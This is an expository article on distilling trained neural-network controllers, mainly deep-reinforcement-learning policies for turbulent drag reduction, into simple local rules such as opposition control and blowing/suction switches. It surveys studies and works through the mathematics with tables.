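# Distilling trained neural network controllers into simple local rules

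## What does it mean to reduce a neural controller to a local rule?

A neural network controller is a trained network that turns sensor readings from a physical system into actions, such as how hard to push a robot's joint or how fast to blow air through a wall. Its numerical weights determine its behaviour, but there are often so many that an engineer who reads them learns almost nothing about what the network will do next. Researchers have replaced trained networks with one-line equations, decision trees and short programs, and some of these far shorter functions control the system about as well as the network did.

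The appeal is mostly practical, since an engineer can check a one-line rule by hand, compare it with rules already in use, and see which sensors it needs. Jagtap (2026), in *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control*, argues that a controller is far easier to certify when its logic can be inspected, which matters a lot where a failure can damage an airframe or cut an engine's thrust. The danger is that a short rule leaves something out and nobody notices until the system enters conditions where the missing part matters.

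### Controller, plant and loop

Control engineers call the system under control the *plant*, whether it is a flow, a robot or a game. The *controller*, which the reinforcement-learning literature calls a *policy*, is the function that turns readings into actions. Together they form a *closed loop*, in which the controller's action changes the plant and the change shows up in the next reading. This loop makes a controller harder to replace than a network that labels photographs, where a wrong label doesn't affect the next photograph. A slightly wrong action leaves the plant in a slightly different state, and the controller then has to act from that state.

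Many of these networks are trained by *deep reinforcement learning*, a trial-and-error method. At each step t, the network receives measurements s(t) and outputs an action a(t), and the plant, usually a simulation, returns new measurements and a single number r(t), the reward. As Jagtap describes it, training adjusts the weights to raise the expected value of the sum of γ^t · r(t) over all future steps, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Training requires neither a model of the plant nor examples of good actions. In *Reinforcement Learning of Control Strategies for Reducing Skin Friction Drag*, Sonoda, Liu and colleagues (2022) used the negative of the wall friction as the reward and set γ to 0.99. Their algorithm trains two networks side by side. The actor is the controller, and the critic estimates how much future reward a given action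 will bring. The algorithm adjusts the actor's weights to favour actions with higher estimates. After training, the critic and the reward are no longer needed, and the controller is a fixed function from measurements to actions.

*Distillation* means replacing the network with a simpler rule built to behave like it. *Fidelity* is how closely the rule's actions match the network's on a stated set of inputs. *Closed-loop performance* is how well the rule does the task when it is in control. A rule can score well on one and poorly on the other. Measuring fidelity takes only the network, the rule and a list of inputs, while measuring performance requires running the rule on the plant.

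### A plant with one number

A small example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Let the plant be a single number x, the distance of some quantity from its target, which changes by

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t),

where u is the controller's action. With no action, x grows by a fifth at every step. Let the network be a single unit,

u = −1.5 tanh(0.8x).

The function tanh is nearly equal to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 or −1 when the input is large. The network therefore pushes back gently when x is small and never pushes harder than 1.5.

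Replacing tanh(0.8x) with 0.8x, an accurate approximation near zero, distils the network into the rule u = −1.2x. Engineers call this step linearisation. Under this rule, the next value of x is 1.2x − 1.2x = 0, so x reaches its target in one step from any starting point.

| x now | Network's action | Rule's action | Next x with the network | Next x with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.57 | −0.60 | 0.03 | 0 |
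| 1 | −0.996 | −1.2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.50 | −6 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 8 | −1.50 | −9.6 | 8.10 | 0 |

How closely the rule matches the network depends on the inputs. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, the rule's action and the network's never differ by more than about 0.03, so the match would look excellent if tested only in that range. When the range extends to 5, the difference reaches 4.5, which is three times the largest action the network can produce.

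In closed loop, the network controls the plant worse than the linear rule that approximates it. Starting from x = 5, the network takes seven steps to bring x to 0.02 (4.50, 3.90, 3.19, 2.35, 1.38, 0.46, 0.02), while the rule does the same in one. Starting from x = 8, the network fails because the plant adds 0.2x at each step and the network can subtract at most 1.5. These amounts are equal at x = 7.5, and above that x keeps growing, from 8 to 8.10, 8.22 and 8.36. The linear rule's output has no such limit, so the rule controls the plant better at x = 8 even though its output there is very different from the network's.

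The example assumes that there is no limit on how hard the rule can push. If the hardware cannot deliver more than 1.5, the rule also has to stop at 1.5, and it too loses control beyond 7.5. It also becomes a much better copy of the network, never more than 0.36 away from it at any x. An engineer therefore needs to know where a bend in the network's curve came from before leaving it out of the rule. Sonoda and colleagues put a tanh at the output of their network to keep the wall velocity within a chosen limit, and a distilled rule that ignored the limit would be a controller for different hardware. The example also assumes that a push immediately has the full effect given by the equation; a weaker or later push would change how both controllers behave.

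### Explaining the network or replacing it

An engineer can keep the network as the controller and use the rule u = −1.2x to describe how it behaves near the target, where it pushes back in proportion to the error. Or the engineer can replace the network with the rule.

Jagtap makes the same distinction between explainable policies, which people analyse after training without changing them, and interpretable ones, whose form people can inspect from the start. Distillation can turn an opaque network into an interpretable controller, provided someone then verifies that the compact law keeps most of the network's performance.

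Using a rule to describe a network requires different evidence from using it to replace the network. A description is only as good as its fidelity to the network. An operator who relied on this rule at x = 8 would expect a push of 9.6 and a return to the target, but the network would push only 1.5 and the system would run away. Because such descriptions are models of a policy and can misrepresent it, Jagtap proposes testing them by intervention. Control should get worse when the sensors that the explanation marks as important are removed, and stay the same when those it marks as irrelevant are removed. A replacement can differ greatly from the network as long as it does the task, but it has to work without the network in every state that arises.

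### What "local" can mean

Researchers use the word *local* for three largely unrelated properties. A rule may be local in its sensors, so that the action at a given place depends only on readings taken nearby. It may use the same coefficients along the whole wall, which is uniformity, though people group it with locality because the two often occur together. Or it may hold only near one operating condition, as −1.2x matches the network only near x = 0. This third property can apply even to a system with no spatial dimension, such as the plant in the example.

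A study of a thin liquid film running down a slope separates the spatial properties well. Belus, Rabault and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting locality and physical invariants to design effective Deep Reinforcement Learning control*, trained networks to flatten the waves on such a film with a row of small jets, up to 20 of them. The simulated film is 300 units long. Around each jet they recorded the film's thickness and flow rate over a stretch of 25 units, and they compared three arrangements:

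- One network receives the readings from all the jets together and sets all the jets at once. Any jet's action can depend on readings from any other, so the controller is neither local in its sensors nor uniform.
- The same small network runs at every jet, on that jet's own readings. This makes the controller local in its sensors and uniform. A single reward, computed over the regions around all the jets, guides the training.
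- The same small network again runs at every jet, but each jet now earns its own reward, computed over a stretch of 10 units that starts at the jet.

A local reward of this kind can speed up training, but it doesn't change the form of the finished controller. Belus and colleagues credit the local reward and the shared network with a considerable speed-up. They avoided a single large network because of its size. With one output per jet, the number of possible combined actions grows exponentially with the number of jets, whereas a shared network is the same size for five jets as for twenty.

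For one class of plants, theory limits how much performance a controller loses by being local and uniform. In *Distributed Control of Spatially Invariant Systems*, Bamieh, Paganini and Dahleh (2002) studied linear plants whose dynamics are the same at every point in space. They proved that considering only controllers that are also the same at every point sacrifices no performance. They also proved that, if such a plant has sensors and actuators everywhere and performance is measured by summing squared errors and squared control efforts, the best controller's weight on a reading falls off exponentially with the distance between sensor and actuator. Ignoring distant sensors therefore makes little difference to performance. Bamieh and colleagues list flow control among the applications, but the theorems don't cover turbulence, which is strongly nonlinear, so the evidence for local, uniform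 rules there has to come from trying them. The theorems also can't show whether a rule that works under one operating condition will work under others in a nonlinear plant, because a linear plant responds in the same proportion to small and large disturbances, so a rule that works near zero works everywhere.

### Turbulent flow between two walls

Some of the clearest examples of networks reduced to rules come from work on reducing turbulence near a wall. The standard test case is *channel flow*, in which fluid moves between two parallel plates a distance 2h apart. The drag of the fluid on the plates is called *skin friction*. Zhou, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Reinforcement-learning-based control of turbulent channel flows at high Reynolds numbers*, put skin friction at about half of the total resistance of an aircraft, up to 90% for a submarine and nearly all of it in a pipeline. *Drag reduction*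 is the percentage by which a controller lowers skin friction relative to the same flow without control.

Turbulence causes much of this friction. Close to the wall, the fluid forms *streaks*, which are long, thin, alternating regions of slow and fast fluid aligned with the flow. Vortices lie among the streaks, with axes that also point roughly downstream. Each vortex carries fast fluid down to the wall on one side, called a sweep, and lifts slow fluid away from the wall on the other, called an ejection. Sweeps increase friction at the wall. The streaks and vortices keep regenerating each other, and Zhou and colleagues cite work showing that this cycle can continue even without turbulence farther from the wall.

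A controller can interfere with the flow by *blowing and suction*, which means pushing fluid out through the wall in some places and drawing it in at others, with no net flow through the wall. In practice, this would require a dense array of tiny jets. Most tests instead use *direct numerical simulation*, which solves the equations of fluid motion on a grid fine enough to capture the turbulent eddies without a simplified model of them. The simulation provides the velocity at every grid point, and researchers can set the wall velocity freely, so they can easily test controllers that nobody could build yet.

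Distances near the wall are measured in *wall units*. Let τ be the average friction per unit area of wall, ρ the fluid's density and ν its kinematic viscosity. The friction velocity is u_τ = √(τ/ρ), one wall unit is ν/u_τ, and a height y above the wall is y⁺ = y·u_τ/ν wall units. The *friction Reynolds number*, Re_τ = u_τ·h/ν, is half the channel's height, h, in wall units. At Re_τ = 180, a sensor at y⁺ = 15 is a twelfth of the way to the centre of the channel. At Re_τ = 1000, it is only 1.5% of the way, which leaves room above it for much larger turbulent structures. Flows at higher Re_τ are closer to those around real vehicles and in real pipes, but take far more computation to simulate. According to Zhou and colleagues, most earlier work on reinforcement learning for turbulence control used an Re_τ of 180 or less.

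### Opposition control

The benchmark for all of these controllers is a rule that people designed by hand. Choi, Moin and Kim (1989), in *On the active control of wall-bounded turbulent flows*, described setting the velocity at the wall opposite to the velocity slightly above it, and the idea became known as *opposition control*. If v is the velocity perpendicular to the wall and y_d the height of the sensors, the rule is

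v(wall) = −v(at height y_d, directly above).

The wall blows against sweeps coming down and sucks back fluid that is lifting off. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) gives the more general form, in which the wall velocity is proportional to the measured velocity. A designer then chooses only the height of the sensors and the strength of the blowing.

The fullest account is *Turbulent Drag Reduction*, a Stanford report by Choi, Moin and Kim. With sensors at y⁺ of about 10, friction fell by about 25%, while suppressing the turbulence completely would have reduced it by 63% in that flow. With sensors at y⁺ of about 5 the gain was small, and at about 26 the drag rose substantially. Reversing the sign, so that the wall moved with the fluid above it, also raised the drag. The power saved was about 30 times the ideal power needed for the blowing, before losses in valves.

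Most of the benefit came from a few strong events. When Choi and colleagues applied control only where the measured velocity exceeded its root-mean-square value, a quarter of the surface was active and drag reduction was 20%. Doubling the threshold left 5% of the surface active and a drag reduction of 15%. A rule can evidently be wrong about most of the wall at any moment and keep over half of its benefit, if it is right about the strong sweeps and ejections. An error averaged over all wall points would not show whether the rule gets these events right.

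Choi, Moin and Kim (1994), in *Active turbulence control for drag reduction in wall-bounded flows*, attribute the control's success to an early effect and a slower one. Soon after the control starts, it holds off the sweeps without changing the main vortices, so the regions of strong shear move from the wall into the fluid. Later, it steadies the layer of rotating fluid at the wall and stops it from lifting, which may cut off a source of new vortices. Zhou and colleagues describe the result as a "virtual wall" just above the real one that fast fluid has trouble crossing.

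Later researchers mostly place the sensors at y⁺ = 15. *Drag-reduction strategies in wall-bounded turbulent flows using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) reports that with sensors at y⁺ = 30, the rule no longer reduces drag and, in the larger of two simulated channels, raises it significantly. With sensors at 15, Zhou and colleagues measured reductions of 24.0%, 22.0% and 18.5% at friction Reynolds numbers of about 180, 550 and 1000. They attribute such declines to the large structures farther out, which reach down to the wall and strengthen or weaken the small eddies there. *Coupled dynamics of wall pressure and transpiration* (2024) cites successes with the rule in some other flows, including boundary layers where pressure rises along the flow and compressible channels at subsonic and supersonic speeds.

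Opposition control is local in its sensing, since each point on the wall needs only one reading from directly above it, and every point follows the same rule. It works over a fairly wide range of conditions, though its performance declines as the Reynolds number grows. The channel used by Sonoda and colleagues has on the order of 10,000 wall points, each with its own action, but a linear rule that is local and uniform in this way has only one free parameter, the weight on v. Reinforcement learning set that weight slightly beyond −1, which is essentially opposition control and reduces drag by 23% in their flow.

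*Linear instability and resonance effects in large-scale opposition flow control* (2021) lists the need to reconstruct the flow above the wall among the main obstacles to using the rule in practice, along with the speed that the actuators would need. Choi and colleagues had already tried using only sensors on the wall. Wall pressure was a poor guide to the velocity above. A signal based on wall shear was a better candidate, because very near the wall v is approximately y²/2 times its second derivative in y, and conservation of mass ties that derivative to how the shear varies from place to place along the wall. The part of this quantity that comes from sideways shear correlated strongly with v at y⁺ = 10, but using it to drive the blowing reduced drag by only about 6%, against 25% with sensors in the flow. In 1997 Lee and colleagues used a neural network for the same task, with only wall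 shear stress as its input, and reduced friction by 20%, according to *Nonlinear optimal control of bypass transition using a receding horizon approach* (2018).

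## How was a rule read from the weights of a turbulence controller?

Lee and colleagues' 1997 network reduced drag by 20%, compared with 6% for the hand-built shear signal, so it evidently used the wall readings better. Its weights were simple enough to write as a formula, and when the formula replaced the network in the simulation, drag fell by the same amount.

### Copying a rule that needs sensors in the flow

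Babcock, Goodman and colleagues (1997), in *Neural networks for active drag reduction in fully turbulent airflows*, called opposition control, which needs readings from inside the flow, successful yet infeasible, and trained a network to imitate it using only measurements at the wall. Its only input was the *spanwise shear stress*, the sideways pull of the fluid on the wall. This stress is proportional to s = ∂w/∂y at the wall, where w is the velocity in the spanwise direction z, which runs across the flow and along the wall. The average flow has no sideways component, so s averages to zero and any nonzero value comes from the turbulence. A vortex lying along the flow pushes fluid sideways beneath it, producing a nonzero s.

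A direct numerical simulation supplies the shear at the wall and the velocity above it. For each wall point, the network's input is the nearby shear, and its target is the blowing that opposition control would have applied there. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the network's blowing and the target. In *Active drag reduction using neural networks*, Babcock, Lee and colleagues (1996) reported that their network learned a function nearly identical to an analytically derived control law, and that a neural controller could keep drag reduced in a simulated turbulent flow.

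A network trained only by imitation may become inaccurate once it takes control, because its actions change the flow and may also change the relation between the shear at the wall and the velocity above. The 1997 controller therefore kept learning while it ran, so that its weights could adjust as the control changed the flow. It used an adaptive inverse model scheme, in which an inverse model takes a result and returns the action that would produce it. As blowing at the wall changed the shear, the network learned to recover the blowing from the shear. Given the shear that the designer wanted next, it then returned the blowing that should produce it.

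The controller acted on a simulated turbulent channel flow at low Reynolds number. Ho, Goodman, Kim and Tai report a 20% reduction in skin friction in the Air Force Office of Scientific Research's *2000 Contractor's Meeting in Turbulence and Rotating Flows* (2000). They interpret the network as, in effect, detecting vortices near the wall and blowing to weaken them, which reduces the momentum that turbulence carries to the wall. This is close to what opposition control does, but it uses far less information.

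### From weights to formula

A controller of this kind can be very small. Number the wall points along z, so that s₁ is the shear one grid spacing to one side of the point of action, s₋₁ the shear one spacing to the other side, and so on. The simplest network computes

φ = f(… + W₋₂s₋₂ + W₋₁s₋₁ + W₀s₀ + W₁s₁ + W₂s₂ + …),

where φ is the wall velocity (positive for blowing), the W's are the trained weights and f is a bending function such as tanh. Every wall point uses the same weights. While the sum stays small, f is nearly a straight line, φ is proportional to the sum, and the list of weights describes the whole controller. A purely linear controller turned out to perform about as well as the nonlinear network, so the bend in f can't have been doing much of the work.

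Lee and colleagues went from the network to the rule in three moves:

1. They watched the weights during training and saw them settle into a stable pattern, concentrated on the wall points nearest the point of action.
2. They wrote that pattern as a formula, which gives the weight of each neighbour from its position.
3. They ran the simulation with the formula in control and no network, and obtained the same drag reduction.

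It matters that the weights settled, because an adaptive controller changes as its weights change. If they had kept changing, the benefit might have come from the constant adjustment, and a formula taken from the weights at any one moment could have failed. Running the formula with fixed weights showed that adaptation was unnecessary once it had found the pattern, at least in that flow. The run also tested the formula's closed-loop performance, not just its fidelity to the network.

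Part of the pattern follows from symmetry, with no training at all. Hold a mirror up to the channel so that left and right change places. The spanwise velocity changes sign, so a reading s₁ on one side becomes −s₁ on the other. The mirrored flow is just as possible as the original and needs the same blowing at the point on the mirror line. A linear rule can satisfy this only if

W₋ⱼ = −Wⱼ for every j, and therefore W₀ = 0.

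Weights with this property are *antisymmetric*. The reading at the point of action has zero weight, and readings at the same distance on either side of it have weights of equal size and opposite sign. A trained network whose weights broke this pattern badly would be suspect, even if it scored well.

### A local sum or a derivative?

The group published two descriptions of the rule. Lee and colleagues made the blowing proportional to a local sum of the spanwise shear stress. *Neural networks for active drag reduction in fully turbulent airflows* describes the actuation as proportional to the spanwise derivative of that stress. A sum and a derivative sound like opposite operations, since a sum usually smooths a signal and a derivative picks out its changes.

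Antisymmetric weights remove most of the conflict. The shortest such sum, with W₁ = 1 and W₋₁ = −1, is s₁ − s₋₁, which is the usual way to estimate a derivative on a grid, apart from a constant. For a longer sum, let the shear vary along the wall as s = sin(kz), where k is 2π divided by the wavelength, and let Δ be the spacing between wall points. The pair of neighbours at distance j contributes

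Wⱼ[sin(kz + jkΔ) − sin(kz − jkΔ)] = 2Wⱼ sin(jkΔ) cos(kz).

Adding up the pairs gives

φ = G(k) cos(kz), with G(k) = 2[W₁ sin(kΔ) + W₂ sin(2kΔ) + W₃ sin(3kΔ) + …].

The derivative of sin(kz) is k cos(kz). The sum and the derivative therefore both turn a sine into a cosine, which shifts the pattern by a quarter of a wavelength. They differ only in the factor that multiplies the cosine, called the *gain*.

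The shift puts the blowing where opposition control would put it. At z = 0, s = sin(kz) changes from negative to positive, so the fluid near the wall is moving away from z = 0 in both directions, as it does where a sweep comes down and spreads out. If G is positive, the blowing follows cos(kz) and peaks at z = 0, directly against the descending fluid. Half a wavelength away, where the fluid near the wall converges and lifts off, the wall applies suction.

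The network's 20% would be hard to understand if its rule were an exact derivative, because Choi and colleagues had obtained only 6% by blowing in proportion to ∂s/∂z. Their method is opposition control with the velocity estimated from the wall.

### The same law from the equations of motion

In 1998 Lee, Kim and Choi tackled the problem without a network. They used *suboptimal control*, which chooses the wall velocity that minimises a stated cost over a very short time ahead. Yugeta and Hasegawa (2025), in *Bayesian optimization of a cost function in suboptimal control*, explain the advantage of this short horizon. Full optimal control optimises over a longer period, but it has to repeatedly simulate the flow forwards and a related set of equations backwards, and store the entire flow in between. When the horizon is close to zero and the cost contains only quantities measured at the wall,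 the solution can be worked out on paper. Like the linear network, it is a *convolution* of the wall readings, meaning a weighted sum over neighbours with the same weights at every point.

For the spanwise shear, the calculation is short enough to follow. Take as the cost the average over the wall of

(ℓ/2)φ² − (1/2)s²,

where ℓ is the price put on blowing. The minus sign means that the controller tries to make the spanwise shear fluctuations larger, which looks perverse in a scheme for saving drag, but the direction of the blowing depends on it. Over a very short time the swirling of the flow has no chance to act, and the immediate effect of blowing comes from pressure and viscosity. Blowing of the form Φ cos(kz) pushes fluid aside near the wall and adds about λΦ sin(kz) to the shear. The number λ depends on the length of the time step and hardly at all on the wavelength, provided that the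 step is short enough.

Now suppose that the shear is S sin(kz). A little extra blowing raises the first part of the cost at a rate ℓΦ and lowers the second part at a rate λS. If ℓ is large enough for a minimum to exist, it lies where these are equal:

Φ = (λ/ℓ)S.

The rule turns S sin(kz) into (λ/ℓ)S cos(kz), so it blows against the sweeps. With a plus sign in the cost function, it would apply suction there and draw them towards the wall. Reversing the sign of opposition control in this way raises drag.

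The gain λ/ℓ is the same for every wavelength. This requirement fixes the weights on a grid. They have to be proportional to

Wⱼ = (1 − cos πj)/j.

Since cos πj is 1 for even j and −1 for odd j, the even neighbours get no weight and the odd ones get 2/j. The weights on one side are therefore 2, 0, 2/3, 0, 2/5 and so on, and those on the other side are the same numbers with a minus sign. With these weights, G(k) is 4[sin(kΔ) + sin(3kΔ)/3 + sin(5kΔ)/5 + …]. This is the Fourier series of a square wave, and it equals π at every wavelength longer than two grid spacings.

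The table compares this rule with a shortened version and with an exact derivative. The first two columns of gains are relative to the full sum, and the derivative is scaled to have a gain of 1 at a wavelength of eight grid spacings.

| Wavelength of the shear, in grid spacings | Gain, all neighbours | Gain, first and third neighbours only | Gain, exact derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 2.00 |
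| 8 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

Four readings per wall point are enough to stay within about 20% of the full rule for the three shorter wavelengths. The error is larger for wide patterns because a narrow row of sensors doesn't span them. An exact derivative responds six times as strongly to the shortest waves in the table as to the longest. If its overall strength is set to keep the blowing moderate, much of the blowing responds to fine-scale fluctuations and little to the larger patterns. That is a plausible reason for the gap between 6% and 20%, though the strength of the blowing and other details of the simulations may also have contributed. The weights (1 − cos πj)/j also fit both of the group's descriptions, since they form a sum dominated by near neighbours and shift each wave exactly as a derivative does.

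### How much the agreement proves

The theoretical law and the network's rule agree closely but not completely. The network's rule takes neighbours across the flow only. The calculation above assumed that the shear doesn't vary along the flow; when it does, the theory multiplies the gain by

k_z/√(k_x² + k_z²),

where k_z and k_x measure how quickly the pattern varies across and along the flow. For a pattern ten times as long as it is wide, this factor is 0.995, and the two rules practically coincide. For one as long as it is wide it is 0.71. Since the streaks and vortices near the wall are long and thin, the difference falls mostly on structures that matter less.

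Lee, Kim and Choi's feedback laws reduced drag by 16 to 22% at a friction Reynolds number of 110. Yugeta and Hasegawa report a 16% reduction with a cost function based on the spanwise pressure gradient, 25% with one based on the spanwise shear, and no reduction with one based on the streamwise shear, which is the friction itself. Their 25% is slightly above the original range, but on either figure the spanwise-shear law does about as well as the network.

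The agreement is useful evidence because the two methods were unlikely to go wrong in the same way. The network learned from examples of a flow without using the equations of motion, whereas the theory was derived from those equations without fitting to examples. A pattern caused by unlucky starting weights, or by stopping training too soon, would not be expected to appear in the theory as well. The match in antisymmetric weights is weak evidence, because mirror symmetry would force them on any sensible linear rule. The direction of the blowing and the use of several neighbours, where a derivative needs only two, are better evidence.

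The two results are also less independent than they look, because Lee and Kim worked on both and both tests used a simulated channel at low Reynolds number. The theory did not identify spanwise shear as the thing to control. Lee, Kim and Choi tried three objective functions and needed simulation to show which of them worked. Yugeta and Hasegawa give a simple explanation for why the most obvious one failed. Even full optimal control optimises over at most about 100 wall units of time (one unit is ν/u_τ²), while the flow needs at least 10 to 100 times as long to settle under a new controller, so an action that lowers friction at the next instant may do nothing for the settled flow. They also recall that Bewley and colleagues, using the longer horizon, reduced friction by at most 20–25% when they minimised its average over that horizon, but suppressed the turbulence entirely when they minimised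 the turbulent energy left at the end.

Yugeta and Hasegawa had a computer choose the cost function. Theirs is a weighted sum of 13 terms built from the shear and pressure at the wall, and the theory gives a control law for each set of weights. They searched for the weights that reduce drag the most with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of past trials to decide what to try next. To compare fairly with opposition control, they set the strength of the blowing separately, matching it at each step to the typical vertical velocity 11.7 wall units above the wall. The search reached a drag reduction of about 20% at a friction Reynolds number of about 110. It rediscovered some previously proposed cost functions but found nothing dramatically better, which suggests that earlier researchers hadn't missed an easy gain among the quantities they could measure at the wall.

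### From simulated blowing to real flaps

The group wanted a short rule partly because it planned to build the controller. Both Caltech papers examine how much parameter variation a physical version may require, and the later one covers both linear and nonlinear controllers. By 2000, Ho and colleagues were designing a single chip to hold the network and its training algorithm. Their actuators were micromachined flaps, small plates that rise from the wall and fall back.

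The simulated blowing took effect at once and exactly where the controller ordered it, whereas a flap has to complete at least one cycle of rising and falling. In simulations of an early, slow, square flap, the strongest effect appeared a short distance downstream and after a small delay. The newer flaps were 2 mm long and 1 mm wide (70 by 35 wall units), and their downstroke had the dominant effect, driving fluid towards the wall behind the flap. The group applied the control strategy that had worked for blowing to an array of these flaps, and also tried another network that predicted streaks of high shear. According to the Air Force Office of Scientific Research volume, neither had yet produced a lasting drag reduction. The group also found that the error from a faulty temperature correction was large enough to explain the falls in shear it had measured earlier in the wind tunnel.

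The 20% drag reduction therefore depends on both the rule and idealised blowing. *Assessment of suboptimal control for drag reduction in turbulent channel flow* reports that, even with blowing, the amplitude and timescale of the actuation significantly affect how much the theoretical laws reduce drag.

### Why these weights were readable

Several features of the problem made the network unusually easy to read, most importantly that f was nearly straight. In a linear network, a given change in one reading always changes the action by the same amount, whatever the other readings are, so one number fully describes that reading's influence. When f bends strongly, or the network has several layers of bending functions, a reading's influence depends on all the other readings, and you can no longer read it from a list of weights.

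The weights were also easier to compare because all the inputs were readings of spanwise shear in the same units. A weight of 2 beside a weight of 2/3 meant that one neighbour counted three times as much as another. If the network had also taken in pressure or velocity, the size of each weight would have depended partly on the units and on how strongly each quantity fluctuates. Weights are also harder to interpret when readings rise and fall together, because training can divide the weight between them in many ways without changing the output much.

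Turbulence in the channel has the same statistics at every point of the wall, so a single set of weights could serve everywhere, and a pattern in those weights applied to the whole controller. Yugeta and Hasegawa's grid has 128 by 96 points on each wall, or 12,288 places to blow or suck. A network with separate weights for each place would have produced 12,288 sets of weights, and noise in the training could have hidden any pattern they shared. Sharing the weights also turned each instant of the simulation into thousands of training examples for the same few numbers, which probably helped the pattern to settle.

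## Can the nonlinear policies of deep reinforcement learning be reduced to a rule?

Most networks trained by deep reinforcement learning are too nonlinear to interpret by reading their weights, as Lee and colleagues did with their 1997 network. Sonoda and colleagues still derived a one-line rule from their networks, and it reduced drag at least as much as the networks did. This was possible because each network took only two readings as input, so a single plot could show its whole behaviour.

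### Two readings and eight nodes

The flow is a channel at a friction Reynolds number of about 150. At each wall point, the network receives two numbers from 15 wall units directly above. The streamwise fluctuation u′ is how much faster the fluid there moves along the channel than the average at that height, and the wall-normal fluctuation v′ is how fast it moves away from the wall. Both are in units of the friction velocity, as is the output φ, the velocity of the blowing (positive) or suction (negative). The network has one hidden layer of eight nodes:

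φ = tanh[c₁σ(a₁u′ + b₁v′ + e₁) + … + c₈σ(a₈u′ + b₈v′ + e₈) + e₀].

Each node takes a weighted sum of the two readings, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function σ to the result. The outer tanh keeps φ between −1 and 1. The network has only 33 trained numbers, which is tiny for a neural network, but you can't tell what the controller does from any single one of them.

Sonoda and colleagues trained their controllers in a *minimal channel*, about the smallest box that can sustain turbulence. Training ran for 100 episodes, each starting from the same uncontrolled flow and lasting 600 wall units of time, with a new action every 0.6 units. This took about a day on one processor core. They then tested the controllers in a full channel with nearly 12 times the wall area. They also tried training in the full channel a few times, but training there was much slower and sometimes failed.

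They first tested a linear controller, which rediscovered opposition control, φ = −v′, in only about ten episodes. Its weight was slightly more negative than −1, probably because they clipped the output at ±1.

They then trained four nonlinear networks on both readings, changing only the activation function σ. In the full channel, these networks reduced drag by 27% to 35%, compared with 23% for opposition control.

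Results looked better in the minimal channel, where two of the networks appeared to remove the turbulence altogether. But they didn't always do so from a different starting flow, and never did in the full channel. Turbulence in such a small box also comes and goes on its own, which makes it hard to tell what the controller achieved.

### Drawing the policy as a map

A plot of the policy has u′ on the horizontal axis and v′ on the vertical axis, with each point coloured by the value of φ for that pair of readings. Opposition control ignores u′, so its plot shows horizontal bands that fade gradually from blowing to suction.

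The trained networks' maps are quite different, with a region of full blowing, a region of full suction, and an abrupt change between them. In two of the networks, the boundary is tilted, so the wall blows when fast fluid comes down and sucks when slow fluid rises. In the other two, the boundary is almost vertical, and the action depends almost entirely on whether the fluid above is faster or slower than average.

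Such a map shows the whole policy, because the controller has no memory, takes two inputs, gives one output and is the same at every wall point. A third input would require a stack of maps, and with more inputs than that the method soon stops being useful. For example, the controller that Zhou and colleagues trained passes the streamwise fluctuations through three layers of 3-by-3 filters with about 19,000 weights in total, so each action can depend on a patch of 49 readings. You could plot how the action varies with any two of those readings, but only after fixing the other 47.

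### From the map to a one-line rule

The maps suggested three features to test: which reading matters, how sharply the wall changes from blowing to suction, and how far the boundary leans. For the near-vertical boundary, Sonoda and colleagues wrote

φ = αu′, cut off at −1 and 1.

The only free parameter, α, sets how sharply the wall responds to u′. When α is small, the response is gentle and proportional to u′. As α grows, the sloping part of the rule shrinks, and in the limit the rule becomes a switch, with the wall blowing at full strength when u′ is positive and sucking at full strength when it is negative. Sonoda and colleagues wrote a matching rule for v′ and ran both families in the full channel over a range of slopes. The table gives their results for the networks and some of the rules.

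| Controller | Drag reduction in the full channel |
|---|---|
| Opposition control, φ = −v′ | 23% |
| Network, σ = ReLU (zero below zero, a straight line above) | 31% |
| Network, σ = leaky ReLU (a slight slope below zero) | 35% |
| Network, σ = sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) | 35% |
| Network, σ = tanh | 27% |
| Streamwise rule, α = 0.01 | 6% |
| Streamwise rule, α = 0.1 | 20% |
| Streamwise rule, α = 1 | 32% |
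| Streamwise switch | 37% |
| Wall-normal switch | 9% |

The best entry in the table has only two adjustable numbers, the limit on the blowing and the height of the sensors. I would not put much weight on the difference between 37% and 35%, though.

Sonoda and colleagues consider 31% and 35% similar and decline to name a best network. By that standard, the switch ties with the better networks.

The networks' abrupt switching could also have distorted the simulation, because a solver that builds the flow out of smooth waves can produce false ripples around a sudden jump. Sonoda and colleagues therefore repeated the main cases with a different kind of solver, and the results hardly changed.

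Sonoda and colleagues distilled the networks only loosely. They took the form of the rule from the maps by eye, then chose its slope by running the rule on the flow, without fitting it to the network's actions. The best rule is sharper than the networks it was based on, and the evidence for the rule is its closed-loop performance.

One of their side experiments comes closer to reading the rule straight from the weights. If σ is a straight line, the eight nodes collapse into a single weighted sum and the network becomes

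φ = tanh(Au′ + Bv′ + C),

with three numbers in place of 33. Sonoda and colleagues trained this version too, and it reduced drag by 29%, against 31% for the ReLU network. They conclude that the bending in the hidden layer isn't critical. What matters is a steep response with a limit on it, and the outer tanh already provides both.

### Why a sharper rule can be worse

Sharpening the streamwise rule keeps improving it until it becomes a switch between blowing and suction, but sharpening the wall-normal rule beyond opposition control makes it steadily worse. Sonoda and colleagues also tested switches that combine the two velocities, blowing when εu′ is at least as large as v′ and sucking otherwise. Setting ε to 0 gives the wall-normal switch, and an infinite ε gives the streamwise one. Drag reduction rises with ε but almost levels off above 0.25. The ReLU network's boundary between blowing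 and suction corresponds to an ε of about 0.5.

The next table applies four of these rules to some example readings.

| Fluid above the wall | u′, v′ | Opposition control | Wall-normal switch | Streamwise switch | Leaning switch, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, moving down (a sweep) | 3, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow, moving up (an ejection) | −2, 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Slow, moving down | −2, −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
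| Slightly slow, moving down | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

All four rules blow against sweeps and suck at ejections. The two pure switches differ only when slow fluid moves down or fast fluid moves up, but one reduces drag by 37% and the other by 9%.

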